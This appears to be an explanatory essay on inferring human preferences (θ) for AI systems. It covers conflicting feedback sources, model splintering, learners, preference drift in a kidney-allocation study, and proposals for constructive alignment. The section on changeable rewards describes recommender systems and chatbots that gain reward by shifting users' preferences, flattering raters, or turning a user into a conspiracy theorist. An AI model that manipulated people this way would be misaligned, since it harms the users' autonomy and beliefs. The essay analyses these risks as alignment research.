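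Separate design had a smaller advantage in follow-up experiments that varied the environments, where it cut time by 25.7 per cent and lost reward by 43.6 per cent on average. The two methods did about equally well when each environment contained only two of the five types of terrain, which made the trade-offs trivial, or all five, which made each separate problem as complicated as the joint one. The saving in time was not significant with three, seven or nine environments instead of the original five, although the rewards were still better. Separate design also lost much of its advantage when only a narrow range of weights produced the right path in each environment.

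Ratner and colleagues generated all the paths from one hidden reward instead of letting participants decide how the robot should move, so a common θ was guaranteed to exist. A designer who cared more about the vase in one room than in the other could produce two paths that no single weight explains. For instance, the first path might require a weight above 5 and the second a weight below 2.

### Sources that contradict each other

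Multiplying evidence together works badly when the sources conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of someone who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. At least one source is misleading, but we don't know which.

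Suppose her words make a preference for toast 1,000 times as likely as one for cake, and her behaviour makes cake 1,000 times as likely as toast. Each source makes pasta one-twentieth as likely as its favourite. If each source's favourite scores 1, multiplying the scores from the two sources gives toast and cake 1/1,000 each and pasta 1/400. If all three were equally likely to begin with, the robot would conclude that pasta is her most likely preference, at 56 per cent, although neither source favours it.

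Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the robot should instead become less certain and consider a wider range of rewards. In another of their examples, an assistant has to book one of four flights: a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 or a one-hour flight for $9. The customer's request for the shortest flight suggests that an hour is worth $9 to her, while her past bookings suggest 11 cents. But she might value an hour at $1, which would make the $2 flight best, or at $2, which would make the $6 flight best. The assistant should therefore consider all four flights and ask her, rather than consider only the $9 and $1 flights that her request and past bookings suggest.

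Their own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, combines behaviour instead of weights. It simulates some runs of behaviour under one reward and some under the other, in random proportions, and then infers a single reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a distribution over rewards. If F₁ and F₂ are the features that the two original rewards lead the robot to collect, every reward in the distribution leads it to collect αF₁ + (1 − α)F₂ for some α between 0 and 1. By the standard of the true θ, this is worth

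α(θ·F₁) + (1 − α)(θ·F₂),

which is never less than the smaller of θ·F₁ and θ·F₂. The robot therefore does at least as well as it would by following the worse of the two sources.

This guarantee is weak if both sources are wrong. In a simulated kitchen, a robot can turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or toast. One source gives cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the other gives toast 3 and cake 0, and both give pasta 1. Neither set of weights would lead the robot to make pasta, so under the basic method it makes dough, which keeps cake and toast possible but rules out pasta. But if both 3s should be 0, pasta is the only food of the three with any value. A variant of the method allows for this case by taking each weight from either source independently, and the robot then leaves the flour alone.

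Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that including the true reward is crucial when the robot moves to a new environment. A reward that only fits the old behaviour can fail there, as it did with the widened shortcut.

### When features come apart

The methods so far assume there is a true θ to find. Stuart Armstrong argues that sometimes there isn't one yet. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, on AXRP, he uses "model splintering" for what happens when the features on which someone built a goal break down. Concept extrapolation means extending an old concept to the new situation, and value extrapolation means doing so for a concept someone values.

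In his toy example, a machine learns from pictures of people. Every smiling person has the word "happy" written on the picture, and every unsmiling person has "sad". The machine gets a reward of 1 for the first sort and 0 for the second. Let s be 1 if the person smiles and t be 1 if the text reads "happy". Since s and t are always equal in the old pictures, the reward

a·s + (1 − a)·t

fits all of them perfectly for any number a. Then the machine learns to change the text. A picture of an unsmiling person with the word "happy" on it has a reward of 1 − a, which could be anything. If a is 1, the machine should make people smile, and if a is 0, it should write "happy" on everything.

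The same thing happens with real happiness. Smiling and saying one is happy usually go together, so we rarely need to decide which matters more, or whether either matters apart from the feeling behind it, but we would have to decide if a machine could produce smiles directly.

Armstrong describes experiments in which machines made this mistake. They were trained on a simple platform game where the coin was always at the far right of the level. They generally learned to go right, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Training on more levels of the same kind would not have helped, because going right and getting the coin would have earned the same reward in all of them.

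A new situation can also combine features that people have so far judged separately. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) asks whether there is anything wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with. Most people would say no, and most would object to brainwashing people into perfect obedience. These judgements don't conflict at present, because hardly anyone can rewrite another person's goals in ten minutes of talk. An AI might be able to, and then the pleasant conversation would also be brainwashing.

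A machine that learned from people's choices would find plenty of evidence that they approve of such conversations. As Armstrong points out, it is hard to tell how much of this approval depends on what conversations normally lead to. It is also unclear what people object to in brainwashing, because brainwashing as we know it combines altered goals with coercion and distress. The pleasant conversation would alter people's goals without coercion or distress, and people may disagree about how bad that is.

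### Unknown or undefined

In such a situation, a person's preferences θ may already have a value that nobody has found out, or they may have no value until the person settles the question.

The best argument that θ is fixed but unknown is that people often answer new questions immediately and predictably. Alice had never thought about lava, but if someone asked her whether the robot should drive into it, she would say no at once, and would say the same next week. She already wanted the robot to survive and is applying that preference to a new fact, so it would be odd to say she had no preference about lava until someone asked. An observer who can't infer a preference from past behaviour lacks evidence of it, but that doesn't show the preference is missing.

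The best argument that θ can be undefined is that on some questions nothing about the person seems to favour one answer. Armstrong's example is how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth. He says the question is undefined, with several possible answers, for people who have never worked it out. Someone who started by imagining a burning museum might settle on a different number from someone who started with a hospital budget, and each might then stick to it. If each would be equally happy with their answer after further thought, it is hard to say which answer reflects a value that already existed.

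Moral history is consistent with both accounts. Armstrong sees a fairly direct path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Someone who thinks values are fixed could say that the principle implied votes for women from the start and people were slow to see it. Armstrong thinks people constructed legal equality out of many conflicting feelings about fairness, and he suspects that if we started again from the same feelings, we might arrive at a different concept. We can't rerun history to find out, but we can run a smaller test by asking one person the same new question in several ways and giving them time to reflect. If the answers converge, that suggests there was a preference to discover. If they still depend on how we asked, the preference was probably undefined.

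If θ is unknown, a machine should infer it cautiously, as Alice's robot does, and asking the person is just another measurement. If θ is undefined, more inference won't help, because there is nothing yet to measure. The person needs to deliberate, and the machine should keep the options open in the meantime. How the machine asks also matters more in this case, because a machine that can predict which wording leads to which answer is in effect choosing the person's preference.

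Asking about everything is impractical, though. Krasheninnikov and colleagues remark that nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how to paint the walls before it would bake a cake. Armstrong suggests compromising on questions that remain open by combining the possible extensions of a value so that each has diminishing returns, for instance by adding their logarithms.

Suppose a budget of 100 can be divided between art and medicine, and the weight on art could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, with the rest on medicine. If the reward is the weighted sum of the two amounts, the best plan spends everything on medicine when the weight on art is 0.45 and everything on art when it is 0.55. If the reward is the weighted sum of their logarithms, the best plan spends 45 on art when the weight is 0.45 and 55 when it is 0.55. Uncertainty about the weight then matters much less, and both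 art and medicine get funded.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, objected that some extensions leave no room for compromise. Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. That fits wanting a high balance forever, but it also fits wanting one only until the Bitcoin blockchain (a public record that keeps getting longer) reaches a certain length, and wanting a low one from then on. After that point, the two wishes are exact opposites. Armstrong accepted that his compromise does not work for directly opposed values, but replied that such a reversal should leave some trace beforehand, such as plans to spend the money. Without any trace, he would ignore the possibility, just as scientists ignore the possibility that a law of nature will reverse next Tuesday.

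### Doubts about even one environment

Both accounts assume that θ was well defined in the old situation. Sceptics doubt even the weaker assumption that people have a coherent set of preferences within each environment, which is a natural fallback for someone who gives up on one θ for every environment.

When someone picks an apple over a bag of crisps, we say that they prefer apples, but we have observed only a tendency to choose them. People's tendencies are often inconsistent even within a single environment. For example, a woman might ask for toast but eat cake at the same table. An observer can call one of these a mistake and the other a preference, but her behaviour doesn't show which is which. Combining a person's preferences from separate environments into overall values doesn't avoid this problem, because it already arises within each environment.

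The essay *Goodhart* concludes from this that people do not have a fixed set of preferences, and that inferring preferences requires choosing a model of the person and the environment. On this view, an inferred reward can be compared only with other inferred values, because there are no true ones. A machine should choose between models by learning how people want it to model them. If the woman wants the machine to take what she says about healthy food more seriously than her lapses, that is a reason to do so, even if a model based on her lapses predicts her lunches better.

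When a person's words, choices and second thoughts all conflict, the sceptic's view describes the situation better than a fixed θ does. It is less convincing for Alice and the lava, where every reasonable model of Alice gives the same answer. It also requires people's views about how to model them to be reasonably stable, and those views could be as inconsistent as their choices. A designer can accept much of the sceptic's case and still use a fixed θ as an approximation wherever the plausible models agree.

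### What makes a change qualitative

Whichever account is right, an observer needs to recognise when past choices don't determine the person's preference in a new one. There is an exact test for this if the reward is linear. Each choice between two options can be described by the difference in their features, Δ, so that the person's preference depends on θ·Δ. If the Δ of a new choice is a weighted sum of the Δs of old choices, its θ·Δ is the same weighted sum of the old reward differences, and the old tasks can in principle determine it. Otherwise, there is a direction v for which v·Δ is zero in every old choice but not in the new one. Adding any multiple of v to θ leaves the old choices unchanged, and a suitable multiple can make either option in the new choice the preferred one.

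The driver's third road passes this test. Going fast there saved half a minute and added an injury risk of one in 100,000, which is ten elevenths of the motorway choice plus one eleventh of the school choice. The risk is higher than on the motorway and lower than by the school, but the choice involves nothing new. If the driver's choices on the first two roads revealed the size of each reward difference as well as its sign, we could work out from them what the driver does on the third.

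The lava example fails because it introduces a new outcome. No old choice involved a difference in the amount of lava, so no combination of old choices can produce one. The example with pictures of smiling people fails because it separates two features, smile and text, that had always changed together. Every old Δ was a multiple of (1, 1), but the choice between a smile labelled "sad" and a frown labelled "happy" has a Δ of (1, −1). An observer who looked only for unfamiliar features would miss this, since both smiles and labels are familiar.

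The test can also miss a crossed threshold. The fine that could make the courier lose the bicycle and the job differed from a harmless one only in being ten times larger, so it was not new as an amount of money. To catch this, the observer has to ask what the larger amount could cause that the smaller one could not, and add that to the list of features. Losing the bicycle then counts as a new outcome, and the choice fails the test. The persuasive conversation crosses a threshold in the same way, when a small increase in persuasiveness makes it enough to replace a person's goals.

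With a long enough list of features, however, almost every situation has one that earlier situations lacked. The blockchain, for example, is longer today than it has ever been, so every choice we make today has a property that no earlier choice had. Armstrong accepts that features splinter constantly in this sense. He places these changes on a continuum, from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a change in our basic picture of the world, after which it may be unclear how to apply an old concept. When Filan asked how a machine could tell an irrelevant new feature from one as important as whether people are still conscious, Armstrong's answer relied largely on human judgement.

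An observer therefore can't identify qualitative changes from the environment alone. The length of the blockchain is irrelevant only because almost nobody cares about it, and a machine has to learn that from people too. It can learn some of this from past choices. If a person has made the same choices while the blockchain grew by hundreds of thousands of blocks, one more block is unlikely to matter. Past choices can't show how much people care about a feature that has never varied, such as whether the people around them are conscious, so the machine has to ask before it changes such a feature.

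## People who change as they act

A person can answer the same question differently on two days even if the situation hasn't changed. They may have learned something, made a mistake, reconsidered or been influenced by someone, and only some of these change θ.

### Why a learner can reveal more than an expert

Giles and Chan simulated people whose θ stays fixed while their behaviour changes because they are learning. In their simplest example, a person chooses between two actions, like two buttons on a vending machine. Button A gives an apple and button B gives a banana, but with probability ε the machine gives the other fruit. An observer sees each choice and each fruit, and wants to know which fruit the person prefers.

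Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 to the person, the other is worth −1, and β is 1. An expert knows the odds, so when ε is 0.4, button A is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to an expert who prefers apples, and button B is worth −0.2. By the Boltzmann formula, this expert presses A about 60% of the time, while an expert who prefers bananas presses it about 40% of the time. Seeing an expert press A twice therefore favours apples by only about 2.2 to 1.

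A learner starts by expecting 0 from both buttons, so its first press doesn't show which fruit it prefers. Suppose it presses A, gets an apple, and values A by that one result. A is now worth 1 to a learner who prefers apples and −1 to one who prefers bananas, while B is still worth 0. The learner who prefers apples will press A again 73 times in 100, and the one who prefers bananas 27 times in 100, so a second press of A is evidence, by 2.7 to 1, that the learner prefers apples.

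The table shows the odds in favour of apples for three values of ε.

| ε | An expert presses A twice | A learner gets an apple from A and presses A again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

The learner reacts to the fruit they get, not to the odds, so ε makes no difference. When ε is 0.5, the buttons are equivalent and an expert's choices reveal nothing about their preferences, but the learner's reactions still show whether they liked the fruit.

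A learner's behaviour can even reveal differences between reward functions that never show in an expert's. Giles and Chan used potential-based shaping to make three variants of a reward function, so that an expert would behave identically under all four. After 500 runs by a learner with a β of 5, the observer was practically certain which of the four was the right one. For an expert, shaping shifts the value of every action in a state equally. But a learner has tried only some of the actions, and the shift affects only the estimates for those. An upward shift makes the learner more likely to repeat actions they have already tried, and a downward shift makes them more likely to try others.

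The observer has to know that the person is learning, though. In a small grid world where θ had 25 possible values, an observer who mistook a learner for an expert gave the true value a probability barely above the 4 per cent expected from guessing, even after 181 runs. Observers who knew that the person was learning, but were somewhat wrong about how, usually did much better. The inferences of the observer who assumed expertise were worst for the earliest runs, which supports the common practice of letting people train before recording their behaviour.

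### Helping someone who is finding out what they like

The person at the vending machine knows which fruit they like and is learning how to get it, but people may also have to learn what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps such a person. In each round, the person asks for one of several options, the robot decides which one to provide, and the person finds out how good it is. The robot sees only the requests. θ describes how rewarding each option is. It stays fixed throughout, but the person doesn't know it at the start.

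Providing whatever the person has asked for most often works if they already know what they like and only slip occasionally, but it can fail badly if they are still learning. Suppose a familiar tea is worth 0.5, and a new tea is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The person always asks for the tea with the better average so far. If the first cups of the new tea are bad, the person goes back to the familiar one. Once those requests are in the majority, the robot serves nothing else, so neither of them finds out that the new tea is better. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot and a person can get stuck like this permanently. The robot can prevent this by occasionally serving each tea, less and less often over time, and otherwise serving the one requested most.

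A poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. Consider a person who asks for the same tea again after a good cup and for a different one after a bad cup. With two teas that are good 80 and 40 per cent of the time, this person would choose the worse one a quarter of the time on their own, however many cups they drank. But a robot choosing the tea for them can infer from each request whether the last cup was good or bad. It can therefore choose as well as if it had tasted the tea itself, and Chan and colleagues show that the pair can match the best possible strategy. An observer who assumed that the same person was a Boltzmann chooser with fixed preferences and a β of 1 would infer from the three-to-one split that the teas differ in value by 1.1, although the true difference is 0.4.

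All of this assumes that the person's liking for the new tea is fixed and that they are gradually discovering it. Someone whose liking grew with every cup would also ask for the tea more and more often, so the robot could not distinguish the two cases from the requests alone.

### The same patients a few days later

Real people also change their answers when they receive no feedback to learn from. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (AAAI 2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they stood to gain, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink.

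The researchers invited people to five sessions, up to three days apart, with 60 comparisons in each. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that people would not recognise these comparisons. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention checks.

When these people saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. They also changed their answers more often when the two patients scored nearly the same under the weights estimated for them.

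Keswani and colleagues take these patterns as evidence that the changes are more than random noise. However, a person with a fixed θ would also change their answers more often on difficult decisions, because Boltzmann noise reverses close decisions more often than clear ones.

The models fitted to people's answers are better evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights to each person's answers in each session, then measured how well the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 new comparisons, after allowing for agreement by chance. Weights estimated from sixty noisy answers are imprecise, so the models would disagree somewhat even if θ were fixed. But if imprecision were the only cause, agreement should not depend on the time between sessions, and it was slightly lower for sessions further apart (a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and time).

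Keswani and colleagues then split people at the median on both measures.

| | Fitted models steadier | Fitted models less steady |
|---|---|---|
| Answers steadier | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers less steady | 55 people | 153 people |

The 153 people who were less steady on both measures were harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the 147 steadiest people. With a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. For the less steady group, the personal models from three of the four training sessions also got worse as time passed after training. A fixed θ with constant noise would not cause this decline, though growing carelessness could.

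Keswani and colleagues tried to separate considered change from noise by looking at how the fitted weights changed. People whose answers were steadier relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide to their preferences, or they may have been tired and used only one or two features to save effort, which would make their earlier answers better. The least steady people kept using many features but changed the weights a lot. They also answered faster than people whose answers varied but whose models stayed similar, which suggests that they deliberated less. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right for a given individual, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

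Because each session contained every repeated comparison twice, researchers could estimate how much of the change is noise. Suppose someone picks patient A nine times in ten throughout the study. Two of their answers will differ 18 per cent of the time, whether they gave both in one session or a week apart. Suppose instead that they pick A nine times in ten in the first session but only three times in ten in the last. Two answers from the first session will still differ 18 per cent of the time, and two from the last 42 per cent, but one from each will differ 66 per cent of the time. The person's usual answer has also switched from A to the other patient, which a change in β alone can't cause. With only two answers to each comparison per session, this method would work better for groups than for individuals.

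The study covered at most about two weeks, and laypeople made the choices with no real kidney at stake. Preferences may change more over years, and a transplant doctor's may be steadier.

### When an assistant can change what a person wants

So far the observer has only watched or provided tea. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider an AI assistant whose actions can change θ itself. In their model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the transitions have the form

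T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The transition function gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the person's next reward parameters are θ′, given the current state s, the current parameters θ and the assistant's action a. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can satisfy the person's preferences on Monday and go against them on Tuesday.

One of their examples concerns Bob, who may turn into a conspiracy theorist. In a simplified version, the assistant shows Bob two videos in a row. Each is either an ordinary video, worth 0 to him whatever his preferences, or a conspiracy video. Bob starts with a θ that values conspiracy videos at −100. Watching one changes his θ so that they are worth +100, and watching an ordinary video changes it back. The table shows each plan's total reward, depending on which of Bob's preferences we use to judge it.

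| Videos | Bob's θ at the start | Bob's θ at the end | Bob's θ before each video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conspiracy, ordinary | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Ordinary, conspiracy | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| Conspiracy, conspiracy | −200 | 200 | 0 |

The assistant should show two ordinary videos if we judge the plans by Bob's initial θ, and two conspiracy videos if we judge them by his final θ. If we instead judge each video by the θ Bob has when it starts, the two plans tie at 0. With a third video, the conspiracy plan would win, because three conspiracy videos are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and three ordinary ones are still worth 0.

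A designer who assumes θ is fixed sees no need to choose between these standards, so the choice depends on how the system gets its feedback. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time count each click as it happens, so they in effect use the last column. Because the algorithm treats all clicks as coming from one unchanging reward function, it can't distinguish clicks gained by improving the recommendations from clicks gained by changing the user's preferences, and it reinforces both. Chatbots often learn from people who compare answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues liken this to judging by the final θ, which can reward a chatbot for flattering or persuading the people who rate it.

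They also prove that, in a simple class of cases where the change is permanent, influencing a person always yields more total reward over a long enough period if the person's average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it. If changing someone's preferences loses 100 units of reward once and gains 1 a day, the gains make up for the loss after 100 days. Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive but can create others. For example, clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so a system that plans only for today would favor it.

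An assistant that judges everything by the initial θ will try to keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already was one when it learned his preferences, even if he later has doubts. Judging by the initial θ can also push people away from it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. By his initial θ, the assistant should turn him into a poet and keep him writing, however miserable he becomes.

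Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find problems with all of them. The most cautious one requires the assistant's plan to be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every θ the person could come to have. If showing Bob ordinary videos counts as doing nothing, the assistant may show him only those, because any conspiracy video loses 100 by his original θ.

We could restore a fixed reward function by making θ part of the state, much as the kitchen robot's features include the heat of the stove. But someone must still decide how much reward a conspiracy video gets when Bob is a conspiracy theorist, and the mathematics doesn't determine this. If the videos were piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers could be the same, and many people would want the assistant to go ahead with the lessons.

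Carroll and colleagues also use θ for a person's whole "cognitive state", including beliefs and emotions. If Bob has always wanted to watch whatever is true and important, and the first video convinced him that the conspiracy is real, then only his beliefs have changed, not his reward parameters in the narrower sense. Correcting the false belief should bring back his old choices.

### Keeping up with new preferences

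If a person's preferences may change, a system could keep relearning them from recent choices. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict someone's next choices from a few examples, without further training. A simplified version worked poorly for people whose preferences, θ, were unlike any in the training data, so they added the time people took to choose as an input.

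The idea is that people decide faster when they care more about the difference. In the model that Sun and colleagues use, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold in favour of one option. If g is the difference in reward, z is +1 or −1 depending on the choice, and t is the time taken, then on average

E[z] = tanh(g/2) and E[t] = tanh(g/2) / (2g),

so g = E[z] / (2E[t]). A person with a g of 4 picks the better option 98 times in 100, and one with a g of 8 practically always does. An observer would need a great many choices to tell them apart, but the second person decides in about half the time.

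Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer, which must convert a summary of the choices into θ by one fixed linear rule, cannot adapt from choices alone. They call such adaptation "fundamentally impossible" and say that response times make θ identifiable again. But the impossibility is a limit of their model, because an observer not restricted to that rule can recover the strength of a preference from how often the person makes each choice, as in the courier's case. Response times still help when there are few examples. In a data set of 42 people choosing between risky combinations of foods, they raised accuracy on new people from 63 to 71 per cent when the transformer was given 16 example choices.

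These tests used new people, and none followed one person through a change. To use the method on someone whose preferences are changing, a designer would have to assume that θ stayed fixed over at least the 16 choices in the example set. Response times can also be misleading. If someone in a hurry starts answering on half as much evidence, the formula's estimate of how much each difference matters to them will double.

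Adapting quickly doesn't address influence either. An assistant that had turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist would learn his new preferences and serve them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat preference change as normal and try to limit how an AI system may contribute to it. They describe θ as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and they model beliefs separately. They then propose five requirements:

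- The system should not add to conflict between the layers, for instance by feeding a craving that undermines a long-term goal.
- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back at the end.
- The system should not shift preferences too far or too fast, compared with a baseline such as what a human tutor would do.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

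Bob's case shows why one requirement is not enough. Two conspiracy videos meet the second requirement, because Bob endorses what happened once he is a conspiracy theorist. They would fail the fourth if the conspiracies are false, and probably the third as well.

Kanwal and Tran report no experiments, and they leave open how to measure a shift in preferences, how much of a shift to allow and which baseline to use. For example, a baseline of no intervention would protect Bob, but they acknowledge that it could also stop a system from helping someone out of an addiction.

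### Reasons behind the weights

Both proposals still have a θ to estimate at any given moment. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences are the right thing to model. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking omits those reasons. Two people may both choose the patient with three children, one because children need their parents and the other because that patient will live longer. An observer who knows only their choices can't tell how each would choose between a parent with little time left and a childless patient with decades to live.

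They suggest modelling a decision in stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as need and fairness, then weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then decides. The weights in θ would come from the second stage, which people may carry out differently each time even if their values stay the same. On this account, someone who changes an answer about the kidney patients may have kept the same values and weighed them differently.

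People may also be unable to balance competing values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom. Someone might prefer neither country, yet not consider them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country should decide the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, so either one option ranks higher or the two are equally good.

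A defender of θ could treat need and fairness as weighted features, much as the kitchen robot treats calibrated distance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this, but object that it still assumes people can always trade one value against another. They also think concepts such as helpfulness are too complex to treat as simple observable features, since judging whether an action was helpful involves working out what the other person was trying to do.

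On this view, if a person is only learning, the system can aim for what they would want with better information, as the robot does with the tea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a partial solution, because people also change through drift, deliberate effort or adaptation to bad circumstances, and their later preferences may be no better informed than their earlier ones. For example, someone may stop wanting an education because nobody would let them have one, without having learned that education is worthless.

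Even so, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a fixed reward function for some purposes. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or do maths homework, they usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, so one set of weights can represent those trade-offs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also find it reasonable to treat preferences as static if a system deals with someone only for a relatively short time and in relative isolation from their wider social life. Kanwal and Tran similarly allow simpler models for systems whose influence is slight and temporary.

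A short time alone is not enough to assume that preferences stay fixed, since some people's answers about the kidney patients shifted within two weeks and Bob's preferences changed after one video. But an assistant that orders one week's groceries faces easier trade-offs and has little chance to change anyone's tastes. If it chose all of a family's meals for ten years, the children would grow up liking what it served.
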